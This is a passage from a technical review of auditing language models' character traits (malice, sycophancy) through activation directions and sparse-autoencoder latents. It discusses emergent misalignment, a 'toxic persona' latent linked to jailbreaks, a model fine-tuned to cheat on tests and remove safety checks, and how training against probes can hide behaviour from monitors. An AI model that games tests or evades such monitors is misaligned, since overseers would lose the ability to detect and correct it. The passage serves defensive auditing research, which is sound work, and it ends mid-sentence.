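Even a direction that excludes style and other speakers can share a component with directions for other traits. The cosines between Martorell and Bianchi's four directions ranged from −0.45 to 0.54. Suppose the directions for malice and sycophancy have a cosine of 0.5. If the activations move two units along the malice direction, the malice readout rises by 2 and the sycophancy readout by 1, even if the model hasn't become more sycophantic.

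With exactly two traits, the auditor can undo this. If the two readouts rise by p and q, and the cosine is c, the movement along the first direction is

(p − c × q) / (1 − c²).

The result here is (2 − 0.5) / 0.75 = 2 for malice and (1 − 1) / 0.75 = 0 for sycophancy. The calculation assumes that nothing else has changed. If hostility or recklessness also overlaps with malice and the auditor didn't measure it, the result will still be wrong.

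Readouts for different traits probably share a component. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built directions for many characters and found that they differ mainly in how close they are to the model's default assistant persona. Instructions to be evil, sycophantic or apathetic probably all move the model away from that default. If so, a rise in the readout for any of these traits could mean only that the model is behaving less like its usual self.

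Auditors should therefore take readouts of several traits and of the position on the assistant axis, and check whether the trait of interest rises more than the overlap would predict. Making the directions perpendicular is less attractive because the result depends on which trait comes first, and the adjusted direction may no longer represent the whole trait. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) addresses a related problem in steering, where changing one trait disturbs the readouts for the next. It trains each new readout on activations shifted by the earlier steering. This helps with steering several traits together, but an auditor examining an unsteered model has no sequence of steering steps to follow.

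### Different directions with the same steering effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many different directions can have the same effect on a model's output, so successful steering can't identify which of them represents the trait. For small changes, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the change in the model's scores for possible next tokens as J × v, where v is the steering vector and the matrix J describes how sensitive the scores are to each part of the activation. If some vector u has no effect on the scores, then J × u = 0 and

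J × (v + u) = J × v + J × u = J × v.

Adding any multiple of u gives another vector with the same effect, so infinitely many vectors have that effect. One gap in the argument is that J changes with the prompt. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, but the proof requires a u that has no effect on any prompt.

Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference to how classifiers scored the output in tests of five traits, including formality and agreeableness. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But the random vectors had length one, while the steering vector was a raw difference between averages and could be many times longer, so the addition may have been too small to matter.

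In another test, the added vector was as long as the steering vector. Adding it changed the next-token scores 54% to 84% as much as steering had in Llama, and 85% to 105% as much in Qwen, so these vectors clearly affected the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that the change was smaller than the difference between steering and a completely random vector, with a ratio of about 0.7 in Qwen. That ratio would be expected even if every direction mattered equally, because two perpendicular vectors of length one are √2 apart, while adding one to the other moves it by only 1, and 1/√2 is about 0.71.

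Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared contrastive directions with the directions of greatest variation in the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two vectors that both do almost nothing would also have similar effects, so the comparison would be more convincing if it included how much each vector changed sentiment relative to no steering.

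The mathematical point is still useful for readouts, even though the experiments are weak. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers ignore the second. Steering with (1, 0) and (1, 1) has exactly the same effect. For reading, the second direction has to be scaled to length one, (0.71, 0.71), and the two then rank responses differently:

| Activation | Readout along (1, 0) | Readout along (0.71, 0.71) |
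| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 3) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 2.1 |

So a steering experiment can't show which readout to trust. But the auditor can compare both readouts with ratings of unsteered responses, and if one predicts the ratings better, the ambiguity matters much less. If the second number were the same in every response, both readouts would rank responses in the same order, so it wouldn't matter which one the auditor used. Non-identifiability is therefore a good reason not to validate a readout by steering alone, but it doesn't give much reason to reject readouts in general.

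### Decoding, steering and prediction

Decoding means recovering a label from activations, such as whether the model was told to be malicious. Martorell and Bianchi's directions did this very well, separating held-out texts by 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations at the chosen layers. This shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it, and the direction may pick up something that is only correlated with the trait.

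Steering often fails even when decoding succeeds. In *The Steerable Self*, adding the difference between group averages shifted personality reliably, while steering with directions from trained probes didn't, although both worked best at the same layers. Steering can also succeed for a superficial reason. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that style cues and simple misaligned traits such as power-seeking are highly steerable, while whole identities are harder to steer. An auditor who sees steered responses become more sycophantic should check that more than their tone has changed.

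Steered activations may not closely resemble natural ones. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a sycophancy vector at one layer, the activations there were further from those produced by a sycophancy prompt than the unsteered activations were. The match improved in later layers. Steering can therefore produce text that shows the trait from an unusual internal state, so its success is weak evidence about the projections an auditor would see in ordinary use.

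Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping to defraud elderly people, and calculated a preference score for each activity. Preference correlated with the readouts for "blissful" (r = 0.71) and "hostile" (r = −0.74) on the activities' descriptions. They then steered the model along 35 emotion directions. Emotions whose readouts correlated positively with preference also tended to raise preference when steered (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the directions influence the model's choices, but the readouts may partly reflect how pleasant the descriptions sound, and the choices were still answers to a questionnaire.

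Auditors most need evidence that a readout predicts new behaviour. They would take readouts from ordinary, unsteered responses, then check whether higher readouts go with more malicious or sycophantic behaviour in different tasks, scored by a different judge or an objective measure. The readout should also predict this behaviour better than a simpler method, such as a judge's rating of the same responses, because otherwise the auditor wouldn't need the activations.

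### A checklist for auditors

1. Choose the layer and the tokens before seeing the results, and report readouts from neighbouring layers as well.
2. Use matched topics to build the direction, then rebuild it from different prompts and check that it gives similar scores.
3. Test it on held-out questions, and compare it with several hundred directions built from shuffled labels.
4. Change the style while keeping the trait the same, then change the trait while keeping the style and length the same.
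5. Include kind responses about malicious people, and villains' speeches that a user asked for.
6. Read other traits at the same time, along with the distance from the default assistant persona.
7. Check that the readout predicts unsteered behaviour in new tasks better than a judge's rating does.

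## Trait readouts from sparse autoencoders

A contrastive direction can only measure a trait that someone thought to look for. If an update made a model contemptuous of its users, an auditor with directions for malice and sycophancy might not notice. A sparse autoencoder provides a huge set of directions that nobody chose in advance, and the auditor can check which of them became more or less active after the update.

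### How a sparse autoencoder works

The network has two parts. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, and a decoder uses the list to rebuild the activation as closely as it can:

z = TopK(W_enc × x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec × z + b_dec

Each number in z is a latent. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. It does not specify which concepts to find, but useful ones tend to appear anyway. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that a large collection of text covers many concepts but any one passage contains only a few, so a network that can use only a few latents at a time tends to give each one a recognisable meaning.

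Each latent has its own direction in activation space, and the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its value and adds up the results. Suppose a TopK autoencoder has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), uses the same directions in its encoder, and keeps only the largest value (k = 1). The activation (3, 4) gives the values 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps the 5 and sets the others to 0, and the decoder rebuilds (3, 4) exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The first latent is then 0, even though the activation's projection onto its direction is 3. In the same way, a latent for rudeness could be 0 on a rude response because a more specific latent for sarcasm was active instead.

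Latents start without labels. Usually, a language model compares texts on which a latent is high with texts on which it is low, and suggests a label for what the high ones have in common. Researchers can test the label by having a language model mark new texts for the concept and checking whether the marks match the latent's values.

### The toxic persona latent

Model diffing means comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning to find what changed. OpenAI researchers used it to study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. In their study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using about 136 billion tokens of text. Only 64 latents could be active on each token. They then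 fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in one of eight areas, such as health or car maintenance, and searched for the latents responsible:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and averaged each latent over the tokens.
2. They ranked the latents by how much they had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned responses, meaning malicious ones or ones that promoted illegal or unethical acts.
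4. They read the texts on which those ten were most active.

The strongest latent was #10, numbered by its rank in step 2. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned responses, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such responses. In both cases, at most 10% of responses were incoherent.

Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent and give five kinds of evidence for the name. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chats, it was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. It was especially active on jailbreaks that assign the model a new personality. Its peak activation was higher on a randomly chosen prompt of this kind than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of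 the time. Steering with the latent made GPT-4o write like a comically evil villain. The words closest to its direction included "killing" and "executions".

This is better evidence than most trait directions have, because it covers both what the latent responds to and what it causes. But the latent measures more than malice. Wang and colleagues interpret it as a type of character with several consistent traits, and steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. One of the texts that activated it most was a news story about an award for sexist remarks, so a high value can come from a passage that quotes someone else.

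The rise in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones. Some of this success was to be expected, because the researchers had selected the latent partly for rising in many of the same misaligned models. A fairer test would use models fine-tuned on new kinds of data.

### Whether the latent gave an early warning

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. The activation of latent #10 rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

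The latent therefore detected a problem that the main behavioural test missed. But these were separate models trained on different mixtures, so the result doesn't show that the latent rises earlier during a single training run. The test was also insensitive to small changes, because a judge rated responses from 1 to 5 and only a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. A model whose typical rating rose from 1 to 2 would still have scored 0%, so the average rating might have given an earlier warning too. In the code mixtures, scores on a test for insecure code rose above their baseline before scores on the broader tests did.

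A second case has the same limitation. GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but latent #10 was more active than in a comparison model. Three other behavioural tests found problems, including more invented facts and more willingness to remove safety checks. The latent's activity would have given an auditor good reason to run those tests, but the auditor wouldn't have needed it after running them.

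Latent #10 also did not rise much in some models that gave misaligned answers after training on human-written data. Those models were often incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think a different process produced their misaligned answers. An auditor who monitored only this latent would have missed those answers.

The original search used prompts that researchers already knew would bring out the bad behaviour. An auditor looking for unforeseen problems won't have such prompts, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. Latent #10 ranked 58th, and three latents for sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the labels of the top 100 would probably have noticed them. But two of the ten important latents weren't in the top 1,000, and an auditor would still need a test of the behaviour to confirm by steering that a latent matters.

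Ranking latents by how much their activation rose also overlooks those whose activation fell. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents at the bottom of the ranking and found several that could realign the misaligned models when steered back up. An auditor should therefore examine both ends of the ranking.

### The same method in four open models

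GPT-4o's weights and OpenAI's autoencoder are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four open-weight models that already had public autoencoders. They compared a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. This is better than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because changes that come from training on the subject itself should cancel out.

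Most of the latents that changed were unrelated to alignment. Vetter and colleagues read the labels of the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most, and chose about 30 per model that seemed relevant, such as latents for manipulation or sarcasm. They then used each of these latents to steer models fine-tuned on good advice, and had a judge rate 240 responses to eight questions at each setting.

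| Model | Latents chosen | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from steering | Rate after training on bad medical advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7% |

The steering rates come from settings where at most 10% of responses were incoherent. The 62% is the best result from many attempts, and is for a Gemma 3 latent that, much like OpenAI's toxic persona latent, is active on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. In the other three models, the chosen latents reached only 2% to 5% on average, while latents picked at random from the same lists reached 0.2% or less. The labels evidently contain useful information, but four out of five latents that sounded relevant did not cause misalignment.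 How much a latent's activation had risen didn't predict how well it steered, so an auditor can't assume that the biggest change explains the new behaviour.

Steering could also reduce misalignment. Steering away from one Gemma 2 latent, for megalomaniacal declarations, lowered it to about 1% in all three subjects. Raising a Llama latent for the model's claims to be an assistant lowered it from 22.9% to 1.7% in the medical model. These rates are close to those of the models trained on good advice (below 0.5%). The security models were harder to correct, and some latents that were very effective at causing misalignment did little to remove it.

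To find out what the latents respond to, Vetter and colleagues measured 23 of them on one million web documents, divided equally among 24 topics. The highest-scoring documents were often about villains, domination or coercive control. Latents for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone on almost any topic. Some adult advertising also scored highly, apparently because of its urgent calls to action. Stylistic confounds of this kind affect contrastive directions too. The documents show what activates a latent but not how the model learned it, and the models' real training data isn't public.

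Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the 1,000 documents that scored highest for each latent, and the latent rose in 21 of 23 cases. They tested behaviour for three of the latents, but models trained on the raw documents often produced web-like text instead of answering the question. Turning the documents into cleaned-up answers to questions didn't help much. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. Training on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote on the same themes produced up to 10.8% misalignment with 5% incoherence. A rise in a latent can therefore be a false alarm, so an auditor still needs to check what the model does.

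### Latents compared with contrastive directions

In *AxBench*, the largest direct comparison, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they had 72 responses that contained it and 72 that did not. They used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction, much as in the contrastive recipe. For the autoencoder, they first used the latent whose automatic label was that concept, then the latent that best separated the 144 examples.

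Each detection score in the table is the probability that a text containing the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A judge rated steering from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
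| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Choosing latents with examples closed about 90% of the detection gap, so most of the problem came from the labels rather than the latents. Wu and colleagues say that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss abstract concepts, which is a serious weakness when searching for character traits. An auditor who searches a list of labels for "sycophancy" could easily end up with a latent for the word "great".

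Counting words did almost as well as the best methods, so most of these concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary, whereas sycophancy and malice often are not. The data may also have favoured methods that learned from examples, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses containing each concept and Gemma wrote the responses without it. A direction learned from these responses could partly detect which model wrote the text.

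Better labels don't fully remove the disadvantage. Peng and colleagues describe 113 detection tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which a classifier using the latents never outperformed one using the original activations. Peng and colleagues point out that a rebuilt activation contains less information than the original.

Later work has strengthened the case for using latents in steering more than in detection. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents by matching them with tags on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with these latents came close to the *AxBench* results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but prompting still worked better. They kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags for each forum, so these were easier cases than the benchmark's 500 concepts. The tags also named subjects, such as baseball, rather than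 traits.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of steering a model on the Big Five traits. Contrastive vectors worked for agreeableness and openness but could shift extraversion and conscientiousness in only one direction, and they left the model unable to answer about 20% of the questions for those two traits. Vectors built with an autoencoder could usually shift a trait in both directions and did almost no damage to the model. These results are useful evidence about steering, but weak evidence about which method gives the better readout.

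Cost depends on whether a suitable autoencoder already exists. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated example, so 144 examples cost under a cent. Training an autoencoder on billions of tokens is far more expensive, although one autoencoder covers every concept it has learned. The public autoencoders for Gemma and Llama are free. Latents need no examples to train, but an auditor needs examples, or a lot of careful reading, to find out what they mean.

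An autoencoder's latents cover many of a model's concepts, but Jørgensen and Hansen note that they aren't guaranteed to include every one. An autoencoder trained before fine-tuning can only show changes in the latents it already has, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, so it could miss a trait that fine-tuning creates. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning may require crosscoders, which learn latents jointly from the model before and after fine-tuning.

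A contrastive direction is the better choice for a trait that the auditor can name, because it takes little compute and usually detects concepts more accurately. Latents have a clear advantage when the auditor doesn't know which trait to look for, as Peng and colleagues also argue. An auditor can combine the two by using latents to find an unexpected change, then writing contrastive prompts for it and testing the resulting direction. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) combines them in the opposite order, using examples of high and low trait expression to rank the latents for each trait.

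*Many Are My Names* (2026) connects the two kinds of readout by steering single latents and measuring how far the model moves along an assistant axis built from averages. An auditor could use this to check whether a newly found latent affects a trait that an existing direction measures.

Few studies have compared contrastive readouts with questionnaire answers, and no published study appears to have done so with latents. The models trained on 5% bad data would be a good place to start, because their toxic persona latent rose even though the main behavioural test found no problem. If their scores on a Dark Tetrad inventory also rose, a questionnaire could have detected the problem using little compute.

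## Comparisons of character across models

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of two models is more malicious. Both can answer the same questionnaire items on the same scale from 1 to 5, so their scores are in the same units, though Contreras found they are a poor guide to how models differ in behaviour. Projections aren't in the same units, because each model has its own activation space. Llama-3.1-8B computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer and Qwen2.5-14B computes 5,120, so the auditor can't multiply a direction from one by an activation from the other. Unrelated models of the same width have a similar problem, since there's no reason to expect the hundredth number to mean the same thing in both. The auditor has to build a separate direction in each model, and a projection of 12 in one can't be compared with a projection of 40 in the other.

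### Rescaling between a model's own extremes

The usual remedy is to express each projection as a position between two reference points from the same model. The low point is the average projection when the model follows an instruction to avoid the trait, and the high point is the average when it follows an instruction to show it:

position = (projection − low) / (high − low)

| | Projection | Low | High | Position |
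| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 12 | −3 | 17 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 110 | 0.30 |
| Model A, if it acted out malice fully | 12 | −3 | 57 | 0.25 |

Model A has the smaller projection but is much closer to its own malicious extreme. Ma and colleagues use a model's position relative to this extreme as the weight for placing the model between two judge ratings.

The last row shows how the remedy can mislead. Suppose safety training has made model A bad at acting out malice, so that its "malicious" responses are only a bit unpleasant. If it could act the part fully, its high point might be 57 instead of 17, and it would look less malicious than model B even though its ordinary responses hadn't changed. The remedy therefore makes a model's ordinary responses look more malicious the more strongly the model resists playing a villain.

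Multiplying by judge ratings, as Ma and colleagues do, partly corrects this but makes the comparison depend on the judge. They also acknowledge that a model's ordinary responses may not lie near the line between its two extremes. If they don't, two models with the same position could have little else in common.

### An audit of 53 traits in two models

Zeng and colleagues sorted traits by how each model responds to steering, then compared the resulting labels for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b instead of comparing projections. Their 53 traits come from four domains: how a clinician treats a patient, general style and disposition, how a teacher treats young children, and how an AI agent carries out tasks.

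For each trait, they steered the model at several layers and strengths, with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The label depends on the baseline, which is the average rating without steering, and the gain, which is the average rise at the strongest setting across all the layers they tried:

- A trait is natural if the baseline is at least 70 and the gain is at most 10.
- It is steerable if the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at least 10, with ratings that tend to rise with steering strength at one or more layers.
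- It is intractable if the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at most 10, or if the model won't produce usable examples.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural | steerable | intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural | steerable | intractable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | 17 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4, plus evil |
| Elementary education | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
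| Agentic | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The models' traits are nearly identical outside the generic domain. All nine agentic traits, including being resourceful and being ethical, are natural in both models. Among the teaching traits, playfulness is steerable in both models, and passion is steerable only in Qwen. The gentler teaching traits, such as patience, are natural.

In the generic domain, gpt-oss-20b expresses more traits by default and also resists more of them. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its later training strengthened its tendencies both toward and against particular dispositions, but they treat this as exploratory because the models also differ in family and size. Intractable traits are not necessarily absent, since they recovered one trait direction that safety training had blocked.

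A board-certified psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. The six natural traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, were all among the desirable ones. The seventh desirable trait, an exploratory stance, wasn't natural in either model, and the psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation.

This is a match on 16 of 17 traits, when about nine would be expected by chance. But the test was easy, because many traits have names that make the answer obvious, such as "premature reassurance" and "boundary-violating". It also relies on a single psychologist. The match shows that, at least according to the judge, both models' default manner with patients is roughly what a clinician would want.

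The labels are based on judge ratings under steering, and none uses a projection of an ordinary response. Zeng and colleagues reproduced 49 of Qwen's 53 labels and 46 of gpt-oss-20b's 52 without steering, using only the baseline rating and any refusal to produce examples. An auditor who wants only the labels therefore gains little from the activations.

The steering part has the same weakness as the rescaled projections. The size of the push depends on the raw difference between the two groups of responses, so a model that role-plays a trait weakly gets a smaller push, which could make the trait look hard to steer. Zeng and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains and losses may be side effects of disturbing the model. For example, steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour rating by 27 points on average.

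The labels also depend on the gain cutoff. Moving it to 5 or 15 changed up to 10 labels per model, although Zeng and colleagues report that moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed none. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b has a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, which fits none of the three definitions, but they count it as steerable.

The labels are also too coarse for the auditor's original question. Sycophancy is labeled "steerable" in both models, but a trait can get that label with a baseline of 5 or 65.

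### Comparing the order of roles and traits

Even without common units, researchers can compare models by checking whether items fall in the same order in each one. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, and averaged the activations for each role. Within each model, they found the direction along which the roles differ most, then measured how closely each role's average lines up with it. This gives each model a list with one number per role, and researchers can correlate these lists across models even though they can't correlate the activations.

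The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. In all three models, roles such as bard and ghost were at one end, and roles such as evaluator and consultant were at the other. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the models' default assistant persona was 0.03 from the consultant end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

Agreement between the models falls quickly after the first direction. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89, but both correlate with Gemma at less than 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.56, and neither has much in common with Gemma. The distance from the default assistant is therefore the only major dimension of character that the study found in all three models.

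Some of the agreement could come from the text, because any model that plays a ghost will write ghostly prose, and the activations come from that prose. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) addresses a similar problem for emotions by building directions in two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, from two sets of stories, one written by each model. In both models, the main axis of the emotion directions ran from unpleasant to pleasant, and its correlations with the pleasantness of the emotions reached 0.76 and 0.83.

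Lu and colleagues also compared each model's default activation with directions for 240 traits. The closest traits included calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama. This is probably the most natural way to use activations to describe differences in character, because it ranks traits only within each model. However, Lu and colleagues didn't check these profiles against the models' behaviour, and their lists include only the traits at the extremes.

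A ranking also can't show a difference in overall level. If every role in one model moved ten units towards malice, the order of the roles and the correlation with another model would stay the same. The method Geng and colleagues used to compare a model with people has the same limitation, because it uses only the relationships between trait directions.

### Mapping one activation space onto another

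A more ambitious approach is to translate between the spaces. Researchers run the same text through models A and B, then use regression to find a matrix M and an offset b that predict one model's activations from the other's:

activation in B ≈ M × activation in A + b

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explains that steering vectors and readouts need different translations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits its maps on neutral text, so they contain no labels for the concept under test. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and the vector v becomes M × v. To translate a readout, the researcher needs a second map, with matrix R and offset c, that takes B's activations back into A's space. Projecting the result onto A's direction w gives

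w · (R × h + c) = (Rᵀ × w) · h + w · c,

where h is an activation in B and Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped. The direction to use in B is therefore Rᵀ × w.

Suppose models A and B differ only in that the first number in B's activations is always twice as large as in A's. A steering vector of (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B, because the same change to the first number is twice as large in B. A readout direction of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because the first number needs half the weight to give the same result. An auditor who read B's activations with the steering vector would give the first number four times too much weight relative to the second.

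The two translations are the same if the map is a pure rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that models' directions for individual words agree approximately up to a rotation. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors translated by the best-fitting rotation scored 5.6 points lower than the model's own vectors on a measure of how faithfully they produced the concept. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a learned map to transfer vectors from small models to larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion version.

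These results are encouraging for steering, but none of the studies uses a translated readout to compare the character of two models. Regression with an offset would also complicate such a comparison, because it makes the average translated activation equal the average real one on the texts used to fit the map. If model B were more hostile than model A while reading those texts, the map would remove the average difference before the auditor could measure it.

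A translated readout could still detect differences in what the two models write. But the auditor could do that more simply by having one model read both sets of responses and projecting its activations onto one direction, which would put all the scores in the same units. These scores would measure only the text, not the internal state of the model that wrote it.

### Reusing a direction on a new version

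Auditors most often need to compare a model with a later version of itself. The two versions have the same width and share a starting point, so the auditor could reuse the earlier version's direction. A model's own base version is at least a better source than an unrelated model. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) finds that persona effects in a base model account for 62% to 79% of those in its fine-tuned version, while another model's effects account for a median of 47%.

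*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* gives the most direct evidence on trait directions. It builds directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points during the original training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Base models don't follow system prompts, so the paper's prompts describe a character called Alex and ask what Alex would do. Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of training, although humour developed much later than evil. Directions from these early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model.

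The chat model's later training has three stages. The first uses example conversations, the second (direct preference optimization, or DPO) uses pairs of better and worse responses, and the third rewards answers that can be checked automatically. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective mainly in the DPO stage, while impoliteness had already become harder to produce in the first stage. The directions usually kept working in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on its chat version.

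All of these tests are of steering, and a direction that still steers a model may be useless for reading its character. The earliest OLMo directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Such a direction is the sum of 0.3 times the final direction and 0.95 times a perpendicular one. A strong enough push along it will still move the model towards the trait. But if activations vary independently and by the same amount along both parts, readings from the early direction will correlate with readings from the final one at only 0.3. Directions from late in training are much closer to the final one and should do better.

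In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) directly tested whether classifiers trained on a model's activations also work on its successors, although the classifiers detected harmful requests rather than traits. He trained them on the activations of four base models to distinguish unsafe prompts, such as one about killing a person, from safe ones with similar words, such as one about killing a Python process. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's chat version and a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model (distillation).

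In the base models, a random unsafe prompt scored higher than a random safe one 88% to 93% of the time. In the successors, this rate never fell by more than about one percentage point, or by more than 1.5 points on a separate set of prompts. Yet the direction between the average safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Larger rotations didn't come with larger drops in this rate, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that the classifier ignores.

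The old classifiers therefore still ranked prompts well, but their scores had shifted. In the base models, they falsely flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. In the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%. The prompts were identical, so more harmful requests can't explain the higher scores. If the same thing happened with a malice readout, an auditor would conclude that the new version was more malicious. So a readout can rank prompts well within each version and still be unreliable for comparing versions.

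A shift like this is likely after almost any fine-tuning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned to show a different trait, on 50 neutral prompts. The activation shifts had a positive cosine in all 276 pairs of versions, including pairs with opposite traits such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. A component shared by all the versions made up about half the length of each shift. If a malice direction overlaps with that component, the malice readout will change even after fine-tuning on data unrelated to malice, such as recipes.

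One way to correct for this is to run the same reference texts through both versions. Suppose the reference texts project to 2 in the old version and 5 in the new one, while the versions' own responses project to 3 and 6. The raw readout rises by 3, but each version's responses are 1 unit above the reference texts. This correction assumes that the shift is the same for every text. A stronger control is another copy of the old version fine-tuned on harmless data about the same subject, like the good-advice models Vetter and colleagues used.

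If a direction rebuilt in the new version of a model is similar to the old one, the old one may be reusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a direction that represents whether the model is being tested. The directions from Olmo's later training stages were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998, while those from the base models had cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 with them. This suggests that reusing a direction between two chat versions is safer than reusing one from a base model.

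But two directions can have a high cosine just because the same component is large in both. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0.98. If activations typically vary ten times as much in the first component as in the second, dividing by that variation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a drop of this kind, from about 0.80 to about 0.31, for a misalignment direction in the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5. Tsatsos also saw raw cosines for one model range from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he used.

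The auditor should therefore collect fresh ratings of the trait for a few hundred of the new version's responses and test whether the old direction ranks them as well as a rebuilt direction does. This test is especially important if the developer used the old direction during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when a model is trained to lower a fixed classifier's score, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. An old malice direction would then give the new version a low malice score because the training had targeted that direction.

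## Fine-tuning experiments: flagging training data

Testing a new version of a model can reveal that its character has changed, but by then the developer has paid for the training. Chen and colleagues proposed using trait directions both to measure the change after fine-tuning and to estimate it in advance from the training data.

### The two measurements

The fine-tuning shift is how far the model's average activation moves along a trait direction v of length one:

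shift = (average activation after − average activation before) · v

Both averages come from the same neutral prompts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains why such a simple measure could work. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which can have the same effect as adding a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector points along a trait direction, fine-tuning acts like permanent steering.

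The projection difference needs only the original model. For a training example with prompt x and response y, the developer has the model write its own response y′ to the same prompt, then calculates

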